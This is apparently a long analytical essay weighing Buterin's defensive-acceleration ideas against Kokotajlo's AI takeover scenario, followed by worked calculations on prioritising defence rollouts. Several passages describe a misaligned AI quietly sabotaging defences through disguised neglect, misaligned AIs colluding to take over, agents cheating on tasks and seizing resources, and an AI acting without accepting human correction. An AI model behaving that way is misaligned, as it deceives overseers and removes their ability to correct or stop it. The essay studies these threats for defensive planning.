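He expects defenders to win against hackers eventually, because developers with good enough tools will find every serious flaw before they release a program. His evidence is a decline in flaws per thousand lines of code. He took this trend from an AI-generated survey, and it describes only the most careful programming. He concedes that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent flaw-finder would do well at first. The backlog of unrepaired flaws from Project Glasswing suggests that this early period could be long even when defenders get the tool first.

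To protect people from AI persuasion, Buterin wants them to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would have help from an assistant almost as capable. Getting such assistants to everyone would take too long on the scenario's timetable, but he thinks it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and key company staff to have them.

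### Defensive acceleration

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, argues that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead it in the right direction. He calls for defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up the development of technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, worries that a central protector can itself become a danger, or use an emergency to take power permanently.

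He therefore prefers to protect potential victims, or "armor the sheep", rather than hunt down attackers. Finding attackers would mean watching everyone for signs of an attack. That requires an authority with enormous power, and a capable AI might take over the surveillance system and use it. Defences such as clean air and secure software leave such an AI much less to take over.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the scenario, agrees that armour is better where it is feasible. But in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot put everyone in body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar, in that the world might survive some misaligned weaker AIs, but the most powerful ones have to be aligned.

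### When the attacker builds the defences

Kokotajlo's main objection is that Buterin's helpful second-strongest AI may not exist. He imagines the leading companies spending 2028 buying, joining or crushing their competitors. Nearly all the systems that invent cures and protective devices would then belong to OpenBrain or DeepCent, and would be part of the plan to take over. People wouldn't have loyal personal assistants either, because in this ending nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

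Such an AI could pursue many defensive projects enthusiastically and neglect the few that would get in its way, without refusing any orders. Abram Demski, commenting on the same post, adds that it could also supply poor versions of those few. If a company ordered ten defences and nine arrived on time, the missing one would look like an ordinary delay. If the AI planned to attack through that gap, the other nine would make people feel safe without stopping the attack.

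Kokotajlo thinks staff would disagree about what the neglect meant. He compares them to the public today, which does not want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power. He says that the company could do much more to limit its own power, but that few people take its failure to do so as proof of bad intentions.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson is more hopeful that people would notice if an AI held back good defences. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be a warning that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to. This check should work best for defences that people already understand, such as air filters, and much less well for those that only a superintelligence could invent, because no expert would know that anything was missing. Davidson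 doubts that a company would go to so much trouble.

Much depends on whether the company already doubts its AI. The researcher Lukas Finnveden argued that a workforce united in wanting these defences could put real pressure on the AI. Kokotajlo agreed, but he had imagined a company where the leaders trust the AI and worry instead about China and terrorists, and only a few junior employees are suspicious. His argument therefore depends on the AI being both misaligned and trusted. The AI has far less opportunity for sabotage if people who distrust it control what gets built, or if they install the defences before it exists.

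Even successful hardening might not be enough. In Kokotajlo's example, France protects its power grid and computer networks from superintelligent hackers, but then has to fight the robot armies that Consensus-1 has built using the American and Chinese economies. Nobody has tested any of this. The account of sabotage shows that a deceptive AI could pass off sabotage as ordinary neglect, but it doesn't estimate how often an AI would try this or go undetected.

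### Whether a six-month lead decides the matter

Kokotajlo fears that if a second company had an aligned AI six months behind the misaligned leader, the aligned AI would lose, because the leader could undermine its countermeasures or think of an attack it had missed. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months.

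Davidson replies that both a takeover and the rollout of physical defences would take years, so a delay of six months seems tolerable. A simple calculation supports him as long as both do take years. If an attack and the defence against it each take 36 months to build, and the defender starts six months late, the defence is 83 percent complete when the attack is ready. If AI cut both build times to six months, the defender would only be starting when the attack was ready.

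The comparison changes if attacking requires much less construction than defending. A laboratory might produce a virus in six months, while fitting air filters in a country's buildings takes 36 months. A defender who started late would again have nothing in place. Slow construction therefore does little to protect against an AI that needs only a laboratory, though it helps against one that needs factories and armies.

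Davidson's argument is also in some tension with Buterin's, which requires construction to be fast enough to finish before the attack. Davidson's requires it to be slow enough that six months makes little difference. Both could be right if, for example, the work takes each side two years. But fast industry doesn't help a defender whose lag is longer than the time the attacker needs.

Practical experience suggests that producing hardware would be slow. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer geohot (2026), whose company sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone, describes wrong parts, components that fail after 20 minutes and chips that warp in the oven. A chip takes three months to make and a cheap shipment from China spends three weeks at sea, regardless of the customer's intelligence. These limits apply to today's industry, and a superintelligence might redesign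 some of it. The same limits would delay both a robot army and Buterin's sensors and filters.

### More developers, more defenders and more attackers

Having several advanced AIs does not guarantee that any of them will help. Finnveden warns that if all are misaligned, they may cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

Davidson asks why AIs would prefer one another to a human ally. A single AI that sided with people could expose the rest. People could also make more credible promises because they have courts and contracts, while AIs plotting a coup would have to trust partners they know to be deceptive. Some AIs might want so little that a few people could provide it.

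Finnveden supports offering such deals but does not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. An AI that wanted vast resources would need a larger share of the future than people are likely to offer. AIs plotting together could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so they would not have to rely on promises. Once AIs are far more capable than people, people may be unable to tell which of two AIs accusing each other is telling the truth. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thinks any deal with a superintelligence would be worthless because people could not enforce it.

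*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes incidents in the summer of 2026 in which groups of AI agents worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. These incidents are some evidence that AI systems can coordinate, which makes collusion more plausible, but they do not show that rival superintelligences from different companies would agree to share the world.

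Having more AI developers raises both the chance that at least one builds an aligned AI that could help with defence and the chance that at least one builds a misaligned AI that others need defending against. Suppose that each of five leading companies has a 20 percent chance of aligning its AI, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single company. But it is almost certain that at least one of the five fails, compared with an 80 percent chance of failure for a single company.

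However, the results may not be independent. Demski notes that companies train their AIs with similar methods and data. If the companies all succeed or fail together, the chance of having an aligned defender is 20 percent no matter how many companies there are.

Buterin still prefers many developers to one. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he criticises a plan defended by Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*. Under this "Plan C", companies that take safety seriously race to get as far ahead as possible, use their lead to make a powerful AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin thinks several groups following this plan would race one another. He would rather spread defensive AI tools widely, and suggests splitting the files that make up a powerful model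 between countries so that no single organisation controls all of it.

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that relying on one dominant AI is dangerous and that hostility to open-source AI has become riskier. He instead favours an international agreement to govern AI development, because he thinks it could work even if attackers generally have the advantage.

### Paying for defences and getting people to use them

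All of this assumes that somebody will pay for defences against a disaster that has not happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for many years, doubts it. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots encourage. He added that even after COVID-19, governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences ahead of time.

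The funding gaps in pandemic preparedness support him. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's $1 billion programme are partial counterexamples, but Anthropic and OpenAI acted only once their own models could find flaws in bulk, and it is much easier to persuade people to pay for a fix to a known flaw than for protection from a hypothetical AI. Private investors have shown some interest too. The start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for defensive technology companies, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

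One of Buterin's proposals in *d/acc* is to make the operators of equipment legally liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Laboratories and data centres would then have a reason to pay for better security, to reduce their risk of ruinous damages. This incentive would be much weaker if the catastrophe would also destroy the courts, so liability should work better for limited disasters than for a complete takeover.

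Defenders face obstacles besides cost. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, friendly AIs would often fail to protect the world. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Byrnes argues that attacking may be easier than defending, that the friendly AIs may lack resources, and that people may not trust them enough to let them act.

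If an aligned AI designed an excellent air filter that cost $10,000 per building, fitting it in a million buildings would cost $10 billion. The AI would have to persuade a parliament to spend the money and a million owners to allow the installation. An obedient AI would wait for their permission, so it could have better technology and still lose to a misaligned AI that prepares an attack without anyone's consent.

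Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The remaining options are drastic: forcibly preventing the creation of any AGI, letting a friendly AI act without accepting human correction, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. He considers all three unlikely, and they could go disastrously wrong. An AI that installed the filters without permission would avoid the problem of consent, but nobody could stop it if its developers had misjudged its goals.

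This is a harder problem for Buterin than the lack of an ally, because it remains even if alignment succeeds. It is least serious for defences that people want anyway. Building owners may pay for cleaner air to prevent colds, and phone makers already send security updates automatically. Defences whose only benefit is protection from a takeover would depend almost entirely on trust and public money.

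### How many years are left

Buterin says his arguments become stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

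Their biggest single reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on that measure.

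On other measures, progress has been slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that numerical indicators had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75 percent in July. The newer forecast puts much more weight on one company's recent acceleration. Even in its most aggressive earlier forecast, the group had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4 percent, so its model was missing something important. The group also warns that it published the new analysis in a hurry.

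Other informed people disagree by more than a decade:

- Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*).
- The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is possible but less likely than not (Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There’s No Time*).
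- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).
- Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will set off runaway progress in AI research within three years. His median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

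An invented example shows how much these differences matter for hardening. Suppose a government starts a programme in January 2027 to fit air cleaning in public buildings. It takes two years to choose equipment and train installers, then equips another 10 percent of buildings each year. In the last column, we assume AI makes both stages three times as fast.

| Superintelligence arrives | Buildings covered at ordinary speed | Buildings covered at triple speed |
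|---|---:|---:|
| End of 2027 | 0% | 10% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 100% |
| End of 2040 | 100% | 100% |

Buterin's argument about industrial speed matters most if superintelligence arrives in 2030, because a large speed-up would then turn a token defence effort into a finished programme. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, the same speed-up would hardly help, and by 2040 ordinary methods would be enough.

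The time to prepare defences may also run out before an attack begins. Mowshowitz distinguishes a visible takeover from an earlier point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. In the scenario, the attack comes in mid-2030, but Kokotajlo says the misaligned AIs and their companies start absorbing their rivals in 2028. Defences planned for 2029 would then depend on the AIs they were meant to stop.

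Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for slowing AI down. Buterin called this the most compelling objection to his original essay, which had no specific plan for delay. If liability rules are not enough, he proposes in *d/acc*, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

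Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. He offers no measurement to support that ratio, and even an emergency effort has to wait for trials and deliveries, as the COVID-19 vaccines did. In the example above, a two-year pause that moved superintelligence from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 would raise coverage from zero to 10 percent at ordinary speed, and from 10 to 70 percent at triple speed. But a 99 percent cut in computing power might also remove much of the AI help that made triple speed possible.

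Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it cannot be ready by 2027, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. Even Lifland and colleagues allow that they could come later. If they do, physical defences begun now could still help, provided that people rather than untrusted AIs decide what gets built.

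## Choosing what to protect first: a worked comparison

Planners who don't know when a threat will arrive can usually try to delay it, start the defence sooner, deploy it faster, protect the most valuable things first, or limit the harm in the meantime. This section uses an invented rollout to compare the benefits of each option.

Suppose an organisation installs a defence steadily, from no coverage to full coverage over 24 months, and attackers gain the capability it protects against at month 6. Exposure is the unprotected share added up over time, starting when attackers gain that capability. One unit-month of exposure equals everything being unprotected for one month, or half of everything for two months.

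When the threat arrives, coverage is 25 percent, so 75 percent of systems are unprotected. That share falls steadily to zero over the remaining 18 months. On a graph it forms a triangle 18 months wide and 0.75 high, so the exposure is:

½ × 18 × 0.75 = 6.75 unit-months

Attackers have as much opportunity as if the organisation had left everything unprotected for almost seven months.

### What each change gains

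| Single change to the plan | Calculation | Exposure in unit-months |
|---|---|---:|
| None | ½ × 18 × 0.75 | 6.75 |
| Threat delayed by three months | ½ × 15 × 0.625 | 4.69 |
| Rollout started three months earlier | ½ × 15 × 0.625 | 4.69 |
| Systems carrying half the potential loss protected in the first six months | ½ × 18 × 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Rollout completed in 18 months | ½ × 12 × 0.667 | 4.0 |
| Interim protection that halves harm | ½ × 6.75 | 3.375 |

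Delaying the threat and starting the rollout earlier have the same effect, because either way the rollout has been running for nine months when the threat arrives. Coverage is then 37.5 percent, with 15 months to go. If the organisation instead finishes the rollout in 18 months, it protects a third of its systems by month 6 and the rest over the following year.

Protecting valuable systems first need not take extra work. The organisation still protects a quarter of its systems in the first six months, but it chooses the quarter that accounts for half the potential loss. The calculation then uses the unprotected share of potential loss rather than of systems.

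The ranking in the table depends on the size of each change. For a rollout that lasts *T* months and starts *s* months before the threat arrives, exposure is (*T* − *s*)² / 2*T*. Finishing three months sooner, in 21 months, would reduce exposure to 5.36 unit-months, which is a smaller gain than delaying the threat by three months. The rollout would have to finish about four and a half months sooner to match that delay. Interim protection would match it if it reduced harm by 31 percent instead of 50.

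The 18-month rollout alone saves 2.75 unit-months, and the interim protection alone saves 3.375. Together they save 4.75, less than the sum of 6.125, because the faster rollout leaves less harm for the interim protection to reduce.

Several modest measures can together give strong interim protection. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to reduce harm from AI that is already widespread. For attacks on infrastructure, governments can deter or catch attackers, operators can block attacks, and hospitals can keep backup power so that a successful attack does less damage. If each measure cut harm by a fifth, independently of the others, the three together would cut it by almost half.

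Bernardi and colleagues also recommend releasing powerful AI models in stages, to give society more time to adapt. In the worked example, postponing the threat from month 6 to month 7 reduces exposure by 0.73 unit-months, while postponing it from month 20 to month 21 reduces it by only 0.15. Delay therefore helps most when much is still unprotected, and it helps only if the rollout continues. If installers stop work during the delay, the organisation still has 6.75 unit-months of exposure, but at a later date.

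### When one gap defeats the whole system

If the rollout covers a weakest-link system, such as the office network described earlier, everything stays exposed for 18 months, from month 6 to month 24. Delaying the threat by three months or starting the rollout three months earlier reduces the exposure to 15 months, and completing the rollout in 18 months reduces it to 12.

Protecting the most valuable machines first leaves exposure at 18 months, because an intruder can enter through any other machine and reach the valuable ones from there. Interim protection has to cover every way in or limit the damage after a break-in. Backups that halve the harm from any intrusion reduce exposure to the equivalent of nine months, but stronger passwords on half the machines do not reduce it. Each month of delay to the threat removes a full month of exposure right to the end, even when the delay is from month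 20 to month 21.

It may be better to change the network so that one gap no longer defeats it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, recommends "firebreaks" that stop damage from AI accidents spreading between firms and infrastructure systems. Suppose engineers divide the network into four equal parts that an intruder cannot cross between, and the organisation finishes one part every six months. Three parts are exposed when the threat arrives, then two, then one:

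6 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.25 = 9 unit-months

This halves the exposure without speeding up the rollout. The organisation can also gain again by starting with the most valuable part.

Where engineers cannot divide the network in time, it makes sense to start with the machines attackers can reach. In May 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the centre advised securing technology at the network's edge first and then working inwards. In that order, a machine that faces the internet can come first even if it holds nothing valuable.

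### Systems that never get the defence

Few rollouts reach everything. If coverage stops at 95 percent, the remaining 5 percent adds this much exposure over the following five years:

0.05 × 60 = 3 unit-months

That is more than the 2.75 unit-months saved by completing the main rollout in 18 months. If one gap defeats the whole system, the window stays open until the last gap is removed, so the same five years add 60 months of exposure.

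CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report from a Washington think tank, expects open-source projects, small businesses and old systems at power and water utilities to lag in adopting AI-based defences. Some old industrial systems will need custom fixes. Small businesses can reduce the problem by moving to cloud services, where they share the defences of large companies, although their connection to the cloud may remain a weak point.

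When no fix is likely, the owner has to replace the system, isolate it or accept the risk. Suppose expected losses are $10 million a month when every system is exposed, and fall in proportion to the share exposed. Leaving the last 5 percent exposed for five years would then cost $30 million, so replacing those systems for $20 million is worthwhile. If the owner was going to replace them in two years anyway, the exposure until then would cost $12 million, and isolating them would make sense if it cost less.

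Isolation is easier if the service can continue without the connection. Jackson advises infrastructure operators to keep manual or older ways of working, even at some expense, in case they have to switch off an AI system they no longer trust. Data centres should likewise be able to cut off one customer's misbehaving AI without shutting down everyone else's.

### Attackers who change targets

The first calculations assumed that attackers choose systems at random and do not react to the defence, but real attackers often react. After British banks introduced PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but criminals began using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines and buying more goods remotely with stolen card details (Böhme and Moore, 2010).

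If attackers always find an unprotected system, the original rollout gives them 18 full months of opportunity, even when a break-in at one system does not endanger the rest. Protecting valuable systems first still helps. By month 6 the organisation has protected the quarter of systems that carries half the potential loss, so the other three-quarters carry the other half. An attack on one of these does, on average, two-thirds as much harm as an attack on a random system before the rollout. The exposure is therefore equivalent to 12 months, the same as if the rollout had been completed in 18 months.

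But protecting the wrong target can increase losses. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender who divides resources between targets without knowing which one the attacker prefers. The attacker sees the defences and attacks once. The defender's best choice is sometimes to leave a minor target undefended, and protecting it too well can leave the defender worse off, even if the extra protection is free.

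For example, suppose that a successful attack on a power station would cost $1 billion and one on a stadium $100 million. An attack on the power station has a 40 percent chance of success, which the defender cannot reduce. At first an attack on the stadium has an 80 percent chance of success, and the defender thinks the attacker is 70 percent likely to choose it. The expected loss in millions of dollars is:

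0.7 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 176

New guards reduce the chance of success at the stadium to 10 percent, and the chance that the attacker will choose it falls to 20 percent. The expected loss rises to:

0.2 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 322

Bier criticises American anti-terrorism grants for spreading money too evenly. Congress guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the total, and an official in a rural county in Washington state complained that the county had received equipment it would not use but Seattle needed. Bier finds that a central planner does better than separate owners, because an owner who protects one site has no reason to care where the attacker goes next.

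This argument is strongest when an attacker can strike only once, as Bier assumes. Software can attack many targets at the same time, as the hundreds of AI agents in the PaperCut campaign did. When it does, hardening one company does much less to push attacks onto another.

### Errors about the date, the threat or the defence

Uncertainty about the threat date increases expected exposure even if the planners' average guess is right. If the threat is equally likely to arrive at month 0 or month 12, the original rollout leaves either 12 or 3 unit-months of exposure, an average of 7.5. If the threat is certain to arrive at month 6, exposure is 6.75. The average is higher under uncertainty because arriving six months early adds 5.25 unit-months, while arriving six months late removes only 3.75.

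The defence may also address the wrong threat. Bier points out that nobody would advise the United States to spend its whole security budget on smallpox, since attackers may be unable to get the virus or may fear infecting their own communities. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that attackers will use a method that the rollout does nothing to stop. In that case everything remains exposed from month 6 to month 24, so the expected exposure over that period is:

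0.6 × 6.75 + 0.4 × 18 = 11.25 unit-months

Completing the rollout in 18 months reduces this only to 9.6, while backups that halve the harm from either method reduce it to 5.6. The less planners know about the coming attack, the stronger the case for measures that work against many kinds.

A defence can also fail everywhere at once if every system uses the same product. Jackson gives the CrowdStrike failure as an example of one company's error spreading through its customers. A failure that left everything exposed for a year would add 12 unit-months. Hurrying to finish in 18 months saves 2.75 unit-months, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a failure by less than 23 percentage points. The real limit is lower, because a faulty defence can also do damage itself.

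### When to start before the threat is certain

Waiting can be sensible when attacks are survivable and show the defender what to fix. In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender faces 25 possible attacks on an asset worth $1 million. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only estimate which attacks are cheapest to carry out. The attacker always uses the cheapest attack that still works, and each success costs the defender $25,000.

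A defender who knows the attacker's costs exactly installs 11 defences at the start. At three increasing levels of uncertainty about those costs, a defender who can add more later starts with nine, seven and three. At the lowest of these levels, this defender's return on security spending is 52.8 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for a defender who must choose everything at the start. At the two higher levels, a defender who must choose everything at the start installs nothing.

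Each attack in the model destroys only 2.5 percent of the asset's value, and the model ignores harm to anyone else. Waiting for an attacker to reveal the weak point may suit a bank fighting card fraud, but would be disastrous against a pandemic virus. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could also be permanent. Even in Böhme and Moore's model, moderately uncertain defenders protect more in advance when defences require a large upfront investment.

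Where early losses would be hard to recover from, planners can compare the cost of an early start with the expected saving. Starting the example rollout three months earlier saves 2.06 unit-months, worth $20.6 million at $10 million per unit-month. If the threat has a 30 percent chance of arriving at month 6 and otherwise never arrives, the expected saving is $6.2 million. The early start is worthwhile if it adds less than that to the programme's cost.

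For secrets that attackers can store, this calculation must use the earlier threat date given by Mosca's inequality. The calculation also ignores the danger that an unfinished defence will provoke an attack, as a missile shield might.

### Dividing a budget between finding and fixing

Software defenders also have to decide how much effort to put into finding flaws and how much into fixing them. In the queueing model by Cosandal and colleagues, the best split makes the discovery rate, δ, equal to the spare capacity for repair, μ − γ, where μ is the repair rate and γ the rate at which new flaws appear. For a fixed budget *b* = δ + μ, that means:

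δ = (*b* − γ) / 2 and μ = (*b* + γ) / 2

Repair gets the larger share because it needs part of its capacity to keep up with new flaws. On average, a flaw takes 1/δ to be discovered and another 1/(μ − γ) to be repaired. When the rates δ and μ − γ are equal, slowing one stage adds more time than speeding up the other by the same amount saves.

Suppose 0.3 new flaws appear each week and the budget is 0.7. The best split is 0.2 for finding flaws and 0.5 for fixing them. With that split, the average flaw lasts five weeks before discovery and five more before repair. Moving 0.1 from either task to the other raises the total from ten weeks to more than 13.

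Balancing discovery and repair matters even more when attackers speed up. In the paper's main example, each flaw leads to an average of 34 successful attacks before defenders repair it. Doubling the AI capabilities of both sides makes that average grow without limit, because attackers multiply at a rate of 0.55 while defenders discover flaws at only 0.5, even though spare repair capacity has risen to 1.2. If the defenders could shift effort from repair to discovery until both rates were 0.85, the same formula would give an average of about 3.8 attacks without a larger budget.

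In practice, defenders can't move effort so freely. In the model, finding and fixing a flaw take equal effort, but AI has made finding much easier, and few people know an open-source program well enough to repair it safely. A repair also ends the danger in the model, so "fixing" has to include installing the update. In Project Glasswing, maintainers received reports more than six times as fast as they fixed flaws, so putting more effort into repair and installation would help more than further scanning.

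### Measurements that should change the plan

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this. To make the cycle work, planners need to know which measurements should change their decisions.

*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) describes a method that London's flood planners have developed for deciding when to commit to new defences. The planners choose a measurement, set a threshold at which they will need new defences, and estimate how long those defences take to plan and build. They then predict when the measurement will reach the threshold and subtract the planning and building time to find the latest date for a decision. Because the prediction is uncertain, they decide earlier than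 the best estimate requires.

One threshold is 70 closures a year for the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect London from high tides. Closing it more often would make it less reliable. Suppose it closes 40 times a year, the number rises by one each year, and raising the riverside defences takes 15 years. The barrier will reach 70 closures a year in 30 years, so planners can wait 15 years before deciding whether to raise the defences. If the number might rise by 1.5 a year, it could reach 70 in 20 years, and they should decide within five.

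Reviews have brought forward several dates in the real plan. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier has moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for deciding how to replace or upgrade the barrier from 2050 to 2040. Downstream, the deadline for new defences is still 2040, but the agency now allows 10 to 15 years for planning instead of five. Planning therefore has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, even though the threat there is no closer.

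The same method could guide the worked rollout:

| Measurement | Warning sign | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 15 percent at month 6 instead of 25 | Speed up the slowest stage and extend interim protection |
| Expected threat date | Forecasts move closer by more than the safety margin | Add interim protection at once, and buy delay if the rollout can use it |
| Flaws awaiting repair | Reports arrive faster than fixes | Move money from finding to fixing |
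| Systems with no fix planned | Their number stops falling | Replace or isolate them |
| Targets of attacks | Attacks move to less protected systems | Recalculate which systems to protect next |

Coverage is worth checking early. If the organisation has reached only 15 percent by month 6 and continues at that pace, it will finish in month 40, and exposure will be 14.45 unit-months, more than double the original figure.

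Planners also need to measure often enough to have time to act. The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its guide *Taking an adaptive approach*. That is reasonable for sea level, which changes slowly, but far too slow for AI hacking, where open-weight models have been matching closed ones within four to seven months. Suppose interim protection takes two months to install and the threat could arrive six months after the first warning. Planners who review every six months might not see the warning until the day the threat arrives, while monthly reviews would leave them at least five months to respond.
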